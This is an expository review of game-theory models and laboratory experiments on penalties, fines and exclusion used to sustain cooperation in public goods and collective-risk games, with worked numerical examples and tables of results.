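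Suppose the stolen water is worth 2 to the upstream farmer, the fine is 10 and watching always detects a theft. Watching costs the downstream farmer 1, and catching a theft is worth 4 to them. In equilibrium, the downstream farmer watches a fifth of the time, so the upstream farmer neither gains nor loses on average by stealing. The upstream farmer steals a quarter of the time, so the average benefit of watching equals its cost. Doubling the fine halves the watching but leaves the rate of theft unchanged. A heavier fine would reduce theft if it also made watching more rewarding, for instance if the downstream farmer received the fine.

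### Penalties that grow with the record

Ostrom found graduated penalties in many long-lasting communities that manage shared resources. Li and colleagues formally define a graduated penalty as one that rises with a member's number of past violations. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, gives a simple version for a two-player game. Each player has a counter, k, that starts at zero and records its defections. The penalty for defecting is λk, where λ sets the severity, so defecting leaves the player worse off once λk exceeds the gain from it.

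In the token game, withholding all 20 tokens gains 12. If λ is 5, the incentives change as follows.

| Violation | Earlier violations (k) | Penalty | Net gain from this violation | Total gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 1 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Third | 2 | 10 | 2 | 21 |
| Fourth | 3 | 15 | −3 | 18 |

A selfish member would free-ride for three rounds, gain 21 tokens and then contribute. Harré expects forward-looking agents to avoid even the lightly punished violations because they foresee heavier penalties later. In this example such agents would still free-ride, because a bad record has no consequences for a member who stops in time.

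Light penalties for first offences become a bigger problem if the group misses some violations. If it detects half of them, a member who commits a new violation expects to lose only 2.5 tokens for each violation already on its record. Free-riding stays profitable until the record shows five violations, which takes ten actual violations on average. A member who can leave and rejoin with a clean record may never reach the heavier penalties. If a project needs every member's contribution, a single unpunished offence is enough to make it fail.

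Harré also suggests letting old violations expire so that an occasional lapse doesn't count forever. This can weaken the rule further, because if each round of compliance erases one violation, a member can free-ride every second round and never be penalized.

A group could avoid these problems by fining members more than 12 tokens for every offence, including the first. The main argument against this is that groups make mistakes. Li and colleagues illustrate this with grim trigger, an extreme strategy in which members contribute until someone fails to, then never contribute again. In the token game, this deters free-riding if the chance of another round is at least one half, since a free-rider gains 12 tokens now and loses 12 in every later round. But if the group mistakes 5 percent of contributions for violations, the first false alarm would come after about five rounds on average and end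 cooperation for everyone.

Graduated penalties greatly reduce what honest members lose to such errors. Over 20 rounds, a member who always contributes would lose an average of about 2.4 tokens under the rule in the table, compared with 12 under a flat fine of 12. The graduated rule saves an honest member about 10 tokens but lets a selfish one gain 21 by free-riding three times. Which rule is better depends on how common selfish members are and how much harm they do. A member's record also helps distinguish honest members from selfish ones, because only about 8 percent of honest members would collect three or more mistaken violations in 20 rounds.

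### When strict penalties do better

A penalty can also grow with the size of an offence, which may help if members differ. Iwasa and Lee (2013) studied such fines in *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous*. Couto, Pacheco and Santos (2020) report in *Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment* that these fines can maximise the members' combined payoff in Iwasa and Lee's model, which leaves out the cost of punishing.

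An example shows why differences between members matter. Suppose each unit of work is worth 0.4 tokens to each of a group's four members, or 1.6 in total. A unit costs most members 1 token of effort, but it costs an injured member 2. If the fine is 1.2 tokens per missing unit, which is what the other three lose, most members will work. The injured member will pay the fine instead, and the group is better off because that member's work would have cost more than it produced. A heavy fixed fine for any shortfall would force the injured member to work anyway.

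Shimao and Nakamaru (2013), in *Strict or Graduated Punishment?*, find that the better penalty depends on whether members keep meeting the same people. They simulated 2,500 players in groups of four. Each player has a threshold and punishes others who contribute less. Strict punishers impose nearly the full penalty on anyone below the threshold and almost none on anyone above it. Graduated punishers reduce the penalty gradually as contributions rise.

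Strict punishment produced more cooperation than graduated punishment when players kept the same neighbours. The only way to escape a strict neighbour's punishment is to contribute more than its threshold, so thresholds and contributions rose together. Graduated punishment did better when players met random partners. Strict punishers then gave up the full payoff needed to punish people they might never meet again. Players also couldn't adjust to the threshold of a partner they hadn't met, and a graduated penalty took less from those who fell slightly short. Penalties that hardly varied with the contribution failed in both settings.

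An unusual feature of the simulation limits how far this result applies. Players with low scores are more likely to die and be replaced by others' offspring, so a player can benefit from harming a neighbour even when doing so lowers its own score. The model also produces less cooperation when contributions are more productive, which Shimao and Nakamaru call counterintuitive. They leave penalties for repeat offenders to future work.

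Couto and colleagues tie the fine for defecting to the number of defectors in a group, so it depends partly on what others do. In their simulations, players face a collective-risk game, and some also pay a tax to fund an institution that fines defectors. The institution can impose fines only if enough players pay the tax. They compared fixed fines and taxes with versions that rise with the number of defectors, keeping the averages equal.

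When the risk of loss was low, graduating both the fines and the taxes more than tripled the groups' success compared with fixing both. Graduating only the fines increased the number of cooperators but did little to increase the number who paid for enforcement. Graduated taxes are low when few players defect, so those who pay for enforcement no longer earn much less than those who don't. Similarly, in Sasaki and Uchida's model, exclusion can't sustain full cooperation if excluders have to pay even when nobody defects.

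## Experiments with people: penalties on everyone or on someone at random

In a laboratory experiment, researchers set the payoffs, change only the rule and compare contributions across otherwise similar groups. If contributions differ, the rule is the likely cause. The cause is hard to establish in a real workplace or cooperative, because groups with different rules usually differ in other ways too.

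But the losses in these experiments are small and temporary. A typical fine is less than a dollar, and a player who loses one round's earnings can still play the next. The players are also mostly anonymous strangers. So these experiments can't directly show how people behave when failure would mean losing their livelihood or being permanently removed from a group.

### Exclusion by lot

In the random-exclusion experiment by Fatas and colleagues, players chose how much effort to put into a team project and could not see each other's choices. After each round, a lottery could exclude members from the group's return, and exclusion was more likely when the group had performed worse.

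Cooperation rose, and Fatas and colleagues link the rise to "hot" responses, members' immediate reactions to punishment. These reactions aren't calculated, because members learn nothing from the draw beyond what they already knew from the group's performance. They might also help explain why cooperation stopped short of full contribution. A group that contributed in full would never exclude anyone, so its members would have no punishment to react to.

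Chapkovski (2021), in *Strike one hundred to educate one*, objects that the design implied the result, because more free-riding raised everyone's chance of exclusion, which made cooperating rational. The rule did change members' expected earnings, so the experiment can't separate that incentive from the immediate reactions. But the incentive is weak when most members free-ride, so the design didn't guarantee cooperation. Chapkovski also notes that participants cooperated more under the lottery but considered it unfair.

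### A fine for everyone or for one at random

In theory, risk-neutral firms respond identically to collective and random fines. Alpízar and colleagues tested whether people do the same in their two-firm pollution game, where the regulator sees only the total cut in emissions.

The players were 16 pairs of Costa Rican coffee mill managers and two groups of students, one of 21 pairs and one of 16. Each player played at least five rounds under one rule, then at least five under the other with a new partner. The table gives the share of rounds in which both firms made the efficient cut of 2 units, and the share in which the pair missed the target. In the remaining rounds, pairs met the target but cut too much or divided the work unevenly.

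| Players | Rule | Order | Both cut 2 units | Missed the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Collective fine | First | 25% | 34% |
| Managers | Random fine | Second | 60% | 23% |
| Students, group 1 | Collective fine | First | 35% | 50% |
| Students, group 1 | Random fine | Second | 47% | 42% |
| Students, group 2 | Random fine | First | 36% | 49% |
| Students, group 2 | Collective fine | Second | 59% | 38% |

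The managers and the first group of students did better under the random fine, but the second group of students did better under the collective fine. All three groups did better under whichever rule came second, which suggests that the improvement came from practice. Students who were new to the game did almost equally well under either rule.

Alpízar and colleagues also conclude that the two rules are equivalent, but one of their tests seems to rest on a copying error. For the games that students played first, they list the same totals for both groups. These totals add up to 105 rounds, but 16 pairs playing five rounds would give only 80. The table above instead uses their round-by-round results, which support the same conclusion.

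Managers and students made different mistakes. Under the collective fine, managers cut more than the target required in 41 percent of rounds, compared with 14 percent for the first group of students. This caution is expensive, because a firm that cuts 3 units while its partner cuts 2 earns 39, when it could have earned 74 by cutting 2.

Managers and students also reacted differently to the random fine. Every manager who paid it made larger cuts afterwards, and two thirds of them chose the efficient cut in all the remaining rounds. Only about half of the fined students cut more in the next round, and about half of those increases were too small and lasted one round. Alpízar and colleagues suggest that the managers were more risk-averse or learned more from the fine. The stakes also differed. A payoff of 74 was worth about $6 to a manager and about 60 cents to a student, although the researchers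 chose these rates to reflect the two groups' incomes.

### Losing everything if the group misses its target

The collective-risk game resembles the all-or-nothing rule, except that whether the loss occurs depends on chance. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reported the original experiment. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, only about half of the groups in that experiment reached the target when the risk of loss was 90 percent, and groups generally failed when it was 50 or 10 percent.

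At a 10 percent risk, players keep more on average if they all contribute nothing than if they share the cost equally, so the failures at low risk don't necessarily count against the rule. At 90 percent, they keep more by sharing the cost, so a group that fails has clearly done worse than it could have.

Players also need to know where the target is. In the original experiment, even the groups that narrowly missed the target knew what it was. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports experiments in which fear of a known threshold made success "virtually assured". Uncertainty about how bad the loss would be didn't change this, but cooperation collapsed when players were unsure where the threshold was.

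The earlier example of a sixth player who can supply the last €20 shows why. At a 90 percent risk of loss, that player does better to pay if the target is known to be €120. If the target is instead equally likely to be anywhere from €60 to €180, paying €20 lowers the chance of missing it only from two thirds to one half. The player then expects to keep €11 by paying and €16 by not paying, so free-riding is again the better choice.

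Communication can help groups coordinate. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that players who could share their feelings and expectations did better, even in culturally mixed groups. Cooperative players kept contributing for longer when the group fell behind, but communication didn't change the behaviour of committed free-riders.

### Playing through programmed delegates

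The original players could adjust their contributions after every round. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people must commit to a strategy in advance. They recruited 460 people to play online in 115 groups of four. Each player had 40 tokens, worth £4, and the group had ten rounds to collect 80. If it failed, the players had a 50 percent chance of losing their remaining tokens.

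In some groups the players chose their own contributions each round. In the others each player programmed a simple software agent, which they couldn't change during the game. They set how much the agent would pay in response to the others' average contribution in the previous round. They could also have it switch to a second strategy once the fund reached a certain level.

Groups that played directly reached the target in 37 of 44 cases, compared with 42 of 71 for groups that used agents. The gap was clearest when players could contribute any whole number of tokens from 0 to 4. In that version, groups that played directly succeeded 91 percent of the time, and groups that used agents succeeded about half the time. When the only options were 0, 2 and 4, the success rates didn't differ significantly.

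When players had three options, delegating groups contributed significantly more than groups that played directly, with an average of about 92 tokens in the first game. Lower generosity therefore doesn't explain why delegating groups failed. Their totals varied widely, so some groups paid far more than they needed to while others fell short. The agents couldn't correct this, even though nearly all of them responded to what others paid. Only 16 of 284 people programmed an agent to pay the same amount whatever happened. Direct players were more likely than agents to pay a lot early on and then cut back.

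The groups then played an unexpected second game, and delegating players could reprogram their agents before it began. People whose delegating group had failed contributed considerably more the second time. Groups that had failed while playing directly tended to contribute less than groups that had succeeded. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people may feel less betrayed by an agent's low contribution because they see it as a mistake. The contrast is tentative, though, because only seven of the groups that played directly had failed.

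The direct players' success is surprising because the groups in Milinski and colleagues' experiment generally failed at the same 50 percent risk. At that risk, paying a fair share and contributing nothing earn the same on average, so payoffs alone don't favour either outcome. The later groups were smaller and played online, but the experiments differ in too many ways to identify what caused the different results.

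### Punishing everyone for one member's act

A single member's violation can also trigger collective punishment, in which the whole group bears the loss. Advocates expect members to pressure one another to avoid the penalty, and potential free-riders to contribute because they don't want to harm the others. Critics expect members who contributed to stop contributing when they are punished anyway.

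Chapkovski describes an early test by Dickson (2007), in which one of five group members could punish the others collectively. When this member earned more if the others contributed, collective punishment increased cooperation slightly and briefly. When the punisher's interests conflicted with the group's, collective punishment reduced cooperation.

Chapkovski's own experiment directly compared collective and individual fines. In fixed groups of three, 108 Columbia University students played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each and a marginal return of 0.5. In each round, a computer had a one-in-three chance of checking a group's contributions. If it found that a member had contributed 10 tokens or fewer, it took 7 tokens either from that member or from all three. In half of the conditions, members could also fine one another after the check, paying 1 token to take 2 from someone else. The table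 gives average contributions.

| Official fine falls on | Members can't fine one another | Members can fine one another |
|---|---|---|
| The offender only | 8.20 | 11.35 |
| All three members | 8.06 | 10.03 |

Collective fines made almost no difference to contributions when members couldn't fine one another. When they could, contributions were lower under collective fines, the opposite of what advocates would expect. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, but there were only nine or ten groups per condition. In Chapkovski's basic regression, which accounts for repeated choices by the same person, collective fines had no significant overall effect.

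The results give little sign that innocent members successfully pressed offenders to contribute. Members cooperated slightly less under collective fines, with the share of contributions below the required level 4 to 5 percentage points higher. But offenders caught by a check tended to contribute more in the next round under collective fines and less under individual ones. The experiment can't show much about retaliation from one round to the next, because Chapkovski hid the members' identities to prevent it.

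The fine was also too small to deter a selfish player under either rule. A player who contributed nothing instead of the required 11 tokens gained 5.5, while the expected fine was about 2.3. With one check in three rounds, the fine would have had to exceed 16.5 tokens to deter this. The experiment therefore tested whether a weak collective penalty encourages cooperation through guilt or peer pressure, and its results don't show what effect a strong one would have.

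Most participants rated collective fines as unfair, and those who considered their rule fairer contributed more. Chapkovski suggests that collective fines failed because people saw them as unfair, although people may also rate a rule as fairer when their group is cooperating. When members could fine one another, men contributed more under collective than individual fines and women contributed less. Chapkovski hadn't planned to study this difference, and the reported averages imply that only eight men played under collective fines with peer fining, so it may well be due to chance.

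Other research also suggests that collective punishment needs more than a financial threat. In *The Promises and Perils of Collective Punishment*, Xiao, Lilleholt and colleagues link compliance to changes in norms and suggest that incentives may crowd out compliance.

### Committing to a collective penalty in advance

A stronger collective penalty can work if members know before they contribute that it will be applied. In *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (Duell, Mengel and colleagues, 2023), groups of four played for 50 rounds. Each member contributed either all 20 tokens or nothing, and the marginal return was 0.5. Members saw the group's exact total, but their information about each individual was wrong 40 percent of the time, so contributors often looked like free-riders and individual punishment was unreliable.

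In one version, members decided whether to punish the whole group after seeing the total. In another, they decided before contributing whether everyone would lose 20 tokens if anyone failed to contribute. The computer picked one member's decision at random and announced it to the group. If that member had chosen the penalty, it applied automatically. A lone free-rider would then gain 10 tokens but lose 20, so full contribution became an equilibrium.

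In the last ten rounds, members contributed 34 percent of the time when no punishment was possible. The rate was about 30 percent when they decided on punishment afterwards, whether they punished individuals or the whole group. Committing in advance raised the rate to about 50 percent for individual punishment and, depending on the regression, to between 62 and 66 percent for collective punishment.

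These figures include rounds in which the group didn't adopt the collective penalty. Across the whole game, members contributed 81 percent of the time when the penalty was in force and 43 percent when it wasn't. Part of that gap exists because cooperative groups were more likely to want the penalty. Because whose decision counted was chosen at random, comparing groups with equal support for the penalty can remove this bias.

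| Members in favour | Contributed with the penalty | Contributed without it | Earnings with the penalty | Earnings without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 55% | 44% | 33.8 | 37.8 |
| 2 of 4 | 76% | 43% | 35.1 | 34.6 |
| 3 of 4 | 92% | 56% | 44.4 | 40.6 |

The penalty clearly raised contributions when two or three members were in favour. When only one was, the increase wasn't statistically significant, and average earnings were lower because groups often failed and had to pay the penalty. Even groups that cooperated more needed time to recover the cost. Over all 50 rounds, members who could commit to the collective penalty earned slightly less on average than those who had no way to punish. They earned about 9 percent more in the last ten rounds, but the evidence for that gain is weak.

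Duell and colleagues attribute the success to combining collective punishment with members' participation in setting it up. But committing in advance also made the penalty certain, whereas members who decided afterwards could back out. None of the main conditions has an equally certain penalty imposed by the experimenter, so comparing them can't separate the effect of having a say from the effect of knowing that the penalty would follow.

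## Experiments with people: exclusion by rank and by vote

In several experiments, the threat of excluding low contributors raised contributions to nearly 100 percent of the endowment. Earnings rose less, because a group that removes a member also loses whatever that member would have contributed.

### Expulsion by vote

*Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005) studied groups of 16 students who could vote members out for the rest of the game. In each of 15 periods, every player received 10 tokens, worth 3.5 US cents each. Each token contributed returned 0.2 tokens to every group member, so each player would earn 32 tokens per period if everyone contributed everything, and 10 if nobody contributed.

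After every period except the last, the group held a vote:

1. Each player saw what every other player had contributed in that period and the two before it, along with their average contribution and earnings so far. Random letters stood in for names.
2. Each player could vote to expel any of the others.
3. Everyone saw how many votes each player had received.
4. If at least half of the current members had voted against a player, that player left the group. Each of those voters paid a quarter of a token. Votes that fell short of half cost nothing.

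Expelled players spent the remaining periods in a second group, where they received only 5 tokens per period and had no vote. At a marginal return of 0.2, contributing benefits a group only if it has at least six members. The second group never reached that size, and most of its members soon stopped contributing.

Some groups played a game without a vote and then one with a vote, while others played two games with a vote. The table shows average contributions as a share of the endowment. In the games with a vote, the averages cover only players still in the original group.

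| Game | First period | Later periods | Average number expelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vote | 67% | Below 20% in the last seven periods | None |
| Vote, after a game without one | 83% | Nearly 98% by period 12 | 4.5 |
| Vote, in the first game | 87% | 90 to 94% until period 14 | 2.25 |
| Vote, in the second game | 95% | 100% in periods 10 to 13 | 1.25 |

When players could vote someone out, contributions were higher from the first period, before anyone had voted, so the threat alone had an effect. Practice can't explain the difference, because groups that started with a vote contributed far more than groups that started without one. Nor did the increase come mainly from removing low contributors, which automatically raises the average of those who remain. Of the 52 players who played both versions and were never voted out, 51 contributed more when there was a vote, and the other contributed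 everything in both games.

Every player expelled by vote was either the group's lowest contributor or the next-lowest, expelled along with the lowest. A few players voted against high contributors, but there were never enough of them to expel anyone. Players voted against nobody 73 percent of the time. Votes that fell short of expelling a player still worked as warnings, since the more votes a player received, the more that player contributed in the next period. Chen's vote-based elimination rule allows no such warnings, because it removes someone after every failed round except the last.

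Expulsion still deprived groups of contributions. Most expelled players had contributed something in the period when they were voted out, just over 6 tokens on average. Had they kept this up, each of the other members would have received about 1.2 tokens per period from them, nearly five times the one-off voting fee. If a group of 16 expels four members and the other 12 contribute everything, each of the 12 earns 24 tokens per period instead of 32. Even so, average earnings, including the expelled players' low earnings, were higher in all 12 games with a vote than in any of the four without one.

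Cinyabuguma and colleagues chose the fee so that the threat of expulsion would not be credible if all players cared only about their own earnings and knew this about each other, since nobody would then pay to lose a contributor. The threat was credible in the experiment because enough players were willing to punish free-riders at their own expense, or at least because others believed they were.

*Ostracism and the provision of a public good* (Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero, 2010) also studied permanent expulsion by vote. Voting was free, and groups expelled members mainly at the beginning of the game, according to *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma* (Solda and Villeval, 2020). An early expulsion gives the threat more time to work, but the group also loses the expelled member's contributions for more periods. Croson and colleagues, summarizing this and similar experiments,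 report that the possibility of exclusion significantly raised contributions and that groups typically voted out their lowest contributors. The gains in earnings depended on the details of the rule.

### Exclusion of the lowest contributor

Croson and colleagues tested their rule that excludes the lowest contributor without a vote, and excludes no one if all members tie. An excluded player lost only that round's return and played again in the next round. The participants were 272 economics students in Valencia, who played two ten-round games in fixed teams of four.

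Each member received twice the team's output, which depended on the average, highest or lowest contribution, depending on the version of the game. The average version is an ordinary public goods game with a marginal return of 0.5. The highest version resembles a volunteer's dilemma. The lowest version represents work that can only go as fast as its slowest part, such as a meeting that can't start until everyone has arrived. The table shows average contributions over both games.

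| Output depends on | No exclusion | Exclusion, forfeited return lost | Exclusion, forfeited return shared among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 31% | 88% | 97% |
| Highest contribution | 35% | 99% | 94% |
| Lowest contribution | 22% | 44% | 77% |

When output depended on the lowest contribution, exclusion without sharing had no statistically significant effect over the whole experiment. An example shows why this version is different. Suppose four members have 20 tokens each, and three contribute everything while the fourth contributes 5. The fourth loses its return and keeps only the 15 tokens it did not contribute. Each of the others earns 32.5 tokens if output depends on the average contribution and 40 if it depends on the highest, but only 10 if it depends on the lowest, which is less than the fourth member's 15.

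In the first round of the lowest-contribution version, more than three quarters of the members who avoided exclusion earned less than they would have by contributing nothing. Excluded members then raised their contributions from about 13 to 38 eurocents, out of an endowment of 50, but the others cut theirs from 37 to 27, and output collapsed. The average of 44 percent doesn't show that, in the second game, four of the six teams drifted towards contributing nothing and the other two towards contributing everything.

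Sharing the forfeited return raised overall output from 26 to 61 percent of the maximum, and members who had avoided exclusion in the first round contributed as much in the second. This happened even though the bonus was small. In the example, it raises each contributor's earnings from 10 tokens to 13.3, which is still less than the free-rider keeps. None of the theoretical models Croson and colleagues considered can explain these results.

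Earnings didn't always rise in proportion to contributions. When output depended on the average contribution, exclusion raised earnings from 65 to 83 percent of the maximum. Earnings would have reached 94 percent at the same contributions if nobody had forfeited a return. Sharing the forfeited returns raised earnings to 99 percent.

When output depended on the highest contribution, almost everyone contributed everything, the wasteful outcome that Croson and colleagues' theory predicts. They report that exclusion raised efficiency from 81 to 86 percent in this version, but they appear to have calculated the two percentages from different maximums. Their reported contributions and output imply that exclusion lowered earnings by about 10 percent.

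Exclusion may not be necessary when members compete for rank. Angelovski, Neugebauer and Servátka (2017), in *Rank-Order Competition in the Voluntary Provision of Impure Public Goods*, gave higher contributors a larger share of the return but excluded nobody. The median contribution was the full endowment throughout the game. When they assigned the shares at random, contributions were significantly lower and declined over time. This suggests that much of the effect comes from competition rather than exclusion, although a median doesn't show whether a minority were free-riding.

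Ranking works best when members have equal means and the records are accurate. Croson and colleagues warn that exclusion may be less effective if members have different endowments. A member with little to give could rank last even after contributing everything. Errors in the records would also undermine the exemption for ties. If four members all contributed 20 tokens but each record was slightly wrong, one member would usually appear to be the lowest contributor and lose their return.

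### When the threat ends

Cooperation under a vote can depend on players expecting another vote. Cinyabuguma and colleagues held no vote after the last period, and contributions fell sharply in that period in all three sets of games. They conclude that players had contributed mainly out of fear of expulsion, and that relying on the threat may have kept them from learning to trust one another. But contributions recovered when players went on to a second game with a vote, which they started by contributing 95 percent of their endowment.

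An automatic rule can avoid this final drop because it also applies in the last round. In the average-contribution version of Croson and colleagues' experiment, final-round contributions were 97 percent with exclusion and 10 percent without it.

*Team Production benefits from a Permanent Fear of Exclusion* (Kopányi-Peuker, Offerman and Sloof, working paper 2015, journal article 2018) tested what happens when the threat of exclusion ends for some members while the game continues. Teams of six workers played 30 rounds, and each worker chose an effort level from 1 to 9 in every round. Output equalled the lowest effort level in the team, up to a maximum of 7. Each worker received a fixed 50 points, plus 20 per unit of output, and lost 10 per unit of their own effort. A manager, who earned the same return from output but made no effort, could see how each worker had performed.

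In one version, the manager could replace up to three workers after any round, at a cost of 20 points each. In another, the manager could never fire anyone. In a third, new workers were on probation for five rounds and safe from firing after that. Fired workers received 30 points per round while unemployed and could return if they were assigned to a later vacancy. Each version also had a noisy variant, in which luck affected a worker's output and the manager couldn't see the worker's effort. The table shows results for the second half of the game, with earnings as a share of the maximum.

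| Manager can fire | Effort, without noise | Effort, with noise | Earnings, without noise | Earnings, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After any round | 7.0 | 7.2 | 99.8% | 90% |
| Only during probation | 3.7 | 3.9 | 66% | 59% |
| Never | 3.0 | 2.0 | 59% | 50% |

Teams with probation did not do significantly better than teams whose workers could never be fired. Workers who passed probation immediately cut their effort, by an average of 1.1 levels without noise and 1.8 with it. Managers had typically kept workers whose effort was above average, but some had probably worked hard only to avoid being fired. Because the lowest effort determined output, one newly secure worker could reduce the whole team's output. Those still on probation then reduced their effort too, though by less.

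Without noise, managers who could fire after any round did so early on and hardly ever after round 10, yet the threat of firing persisted. Workers tried harder after seeing a colleague fired. New hires put in about as much effort as existing workers, which suggests that firing helped mainly by disciplining the team rather than by bringing in better people.

Exclusion worked here even though output depended on the lowest effort, a condition in which it had failed in Croson and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that the manager replaced the low performer. In the earlier experiment, an excluded member lost its return but stayed in the team, so its low contribution still limited everyone's output. Replacement also kept the team the same size, whereas the groups that voted to expel members became smaller.

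Letting players choose their partners has a similar effect. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2012), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, found that players coordinated on the best outcome when they could choose whom to interact with, whatever the group's size. They earned 40 to 60 percent more than players without that choice. Croson and colleagues attribute the result to high performers excluding low performers, who then learned to perform well.

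The noisy variant tests whether exclusion still works when a manager can't be sure who slacked. Managers became more lenient, but they also fired more often, doing so 32 percent of the time when they could, compared with 21 percent without noise. Workers kept their effort high. Bad luck caused almost all of the loss in earnings, since teams would have earned 99.7 percent of the maximum if output had matched their effort.

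But this noise was mild. For most effort levels, a worker's product matched their effort half the time and was never off by more than two levels. In Duell and colleagues' experiment, where information about individuals was wrong 40 percent of the time, punishing individuals after the fact didn't raise contributions. Together, the two experiments suggest that exclusion can tolerate some error as long as the records still separate free-riders from contributors.

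### Returning after exclusion

Some fired workers later returned to the team. When managers could fire after any round and there was no noise, these workers put in 74 percent of their colleagues' average effort before being fired and 98 percent after returning. The effect was weaker in the probation version and wasn't statistically significant.

Solda and Villeval studied readmission more directly, with 208 participants in Lyon who played 20 rounds in groups of four. Each group started every round with a shared account of 20 tokens per active member, and each member could withdraw up to 20. Each active member earned 0.4 for every token left in the account. The incentives match those of a public goods game with a marginal return of 0.4, but members free-ride by taking tokens instead of keeping them.

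After seeing the withdrawals, members could vote to exclude one another at no charge. Two votes were enough to exclude a member, who received 10 tokens per round while excluded and then returned to the same group. In some groups exclusion lasted one round, in others three, and in the rest the members voted on a length of one to three rounds. The withdrawals in the table are averages for rounds with at least three active members, while the earnings include everyone.

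| Length of exclusion | Average withdrawal, out of 20 | Average earnings | Returning members who voted to exclude everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusion | 16.9 | 21.9 | Not applicable |
| One round | 10.1 | 21.6 | 43% |
| Three rounds | 5.0 | 22.6 | 27% |
| One to three rounds, by vote | 7.3 | 22.5 | 8% after one round, 50% after two, 46% after three |

Exclusion greatly reduced free-riding, but average earnings didn't change significantly, mainly because each exclusion took 20 tokens out of the shared account. When no one withdraws anything, each member earns 32 tokens in a group of four, 24 in a group of three and 16 in a group of two. Excluding a member lowers the others' earnings unless that member would have withdrawn all 20 tokens. Under the three-round rule, excluded members had withdrawn only 12.3 tokens on average before the vote, and the 7.7 tokens they left in the account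 were worth about 3.1 per round to each of the others.

When the experimenters fixed the length of exclusion, members withdrew less and excluded one another less often under the three-round rule than under the one-round rule. After accounting for members' and groups' earlier behaviour, Solda and Villeval found that members excluded for three rounds withdrew about 4 tokens less after returning than those excluded for one.

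The pattern reversed when members chose the length of exclusion themselves. Those excluded for two or three rounds withdrew about 3 tokens more on their return than those excluded for one. They were also much more likely to retaliate by voting to exclude everyone else. Solda and Villeval suggest that people resent a long exclusion more when the group could have chosen a short one, and see a short one as a sign of forgiveness. However, groups gave longer exclusions to persistent free-riders, who might have behaved worse on their return anyway. Controlling for how much they withdrew just before the vote doesn't fully rule this out.

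Permanent exclusion may deter more than brief exclusion. Kittel and Neuhofer, in *Long-and Short-term Exclusion in the Public Goods Game*, note that in standard game theory the length of exclusion shouldn't matter if voting is costly, because selfish players won't carry out the threat. But according to Solda and Villeval, a 2015 experiment by Neuhofer and Kittel found that permanent exclusion had a stronger effect than exclusion for one round. Under a permanent rule, an excluded member can't return and cooperate, so the group loses more whenever the threat fails.

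### Whether groups choose to have the threat

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided whether exclusion was possible. *Voting on the Threat of Exclusion in a Public Goods Experiment*, by Dannenberg, Haita-Falah and Zitzelsberger, instead let groups vote on whether to allow it. Allowing exclusion was free in one version and reduced every member's endowment in another. A significant share of groups allowed it even when they had to pay, and support grew over time.

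Average contributions were significantly higher when exclusion was possible. Part of the increase came from removing low contributors, but high contributors also kept cooperating at a higher level than they did without the rule.

Generous people might be more likely to vote for exclusion, which would make the rule look more effective than it is. Members who voted for it contributed more than those who voted against it, but only when the rule was in force. Dannenberg and colleagues attribute their results to a mix of selfish players and players who also care about others. Supporters of exclusion may be willing to contribute a lot only if they have some protection against free-riders.

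## Experiments with people: fines by fellow members and graduated penalties

A fined member, unlike an expelled one, stays in the group and can contribute more in the next round. But fines use up tokens, so they can leave the group poorer even when they raise contributions.

### Contributions with and without fines

In the standard design, members see what each contributed and can then pay to reduce one another's earnings. If they all cared only about money and knew this about each other, nobody would pay to fine anyone, so the threat of fines would not affect contributions. Fehr and Gächter tested this prediction with 112 students, who each played ten periods with fines and ten without. Forty of them stayed in the same group of four throughout. The other 72 joined new, randomly chosen groups every period, so they had almost no chance of meeting the same three people again. The table gives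 average contributions out of 20 tokens.

| Groups | All periods, no fines | All periods, fines | Last period, no fines | Last period, fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New every period | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Contributions rose as soon as members could fine each other and dropped as soon as they no longer could. In fixed groups, 82.5 percent of members contributed everything in the last period with fines, while 53 percent of the same people contributed nothing in the last period without them.

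In the last period, nobody can gain from future cooperation, so fixed and changing groups face the same incentives. Yet fixed groups contributed 50 percent more. Fehr and Gächter suggest that members with a shared history can settle on a common standard. Members of changing groups never settled on one, and in the last period their most common contribution, 15 tokens, accounted for only 14 percent of decisions.

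Members might have paid to fine free-riders in the hope of meeting them again after they had improved. To rule this out, Fehr and Gächter ran two more sessions in which no one met anyone twice. Contributions were not significantly different, and members still fined free-riders in the last period. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger. They asked 33 people who hadn't played to imagine meeting someone who gave 2 tokens when the other three had given 14 to 18. The median anger rating was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4 when the others had given 3 to 7. Because people only imagined these situations, their ratings make the explanation plausible but don't show that anger drove the fines in the game.

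The fines gave members a financial reason to contribute. In fixed groups, someone who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which took away about two thirds of that period's earnings. Fehr and Gächter's estimates imply that if everyone else in a fixed group contributed in full, withholding one token gained a member 0.6 tokens but cost about 1.3 in fines. In changing groups, at their average level of contributions, withholding one more token cost about 0.7 in fines, only slightly more than it gained. This may help explain why those groups stopped well short of full contribution.

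Fined members also responded quickly. In fixed groups, members fined after contributing less than 20 tokens gave more in the next period in 89 percent of cases, by an average of 4.6 tokens. In changing groups, they gave more in 78 percent of cases, by an average of 3.8 tokens. Some of these members would probably have given more anyway after an unusually low contribution.

### Fines on members who contributed

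Members also fined people who had given more than average, though much less heavily. From a questionnaire, Fehr and Gächter list five possible reasons:

- Some fines may have been mistakes. Members could punish but not reward, so every error counted as a punishment.
- Very generous members may have thought that even above-average contributions were too low.
- Some members may have wanted to earn more than everyone else.
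- Free-riders who expected contributors to fine them may have struck first.
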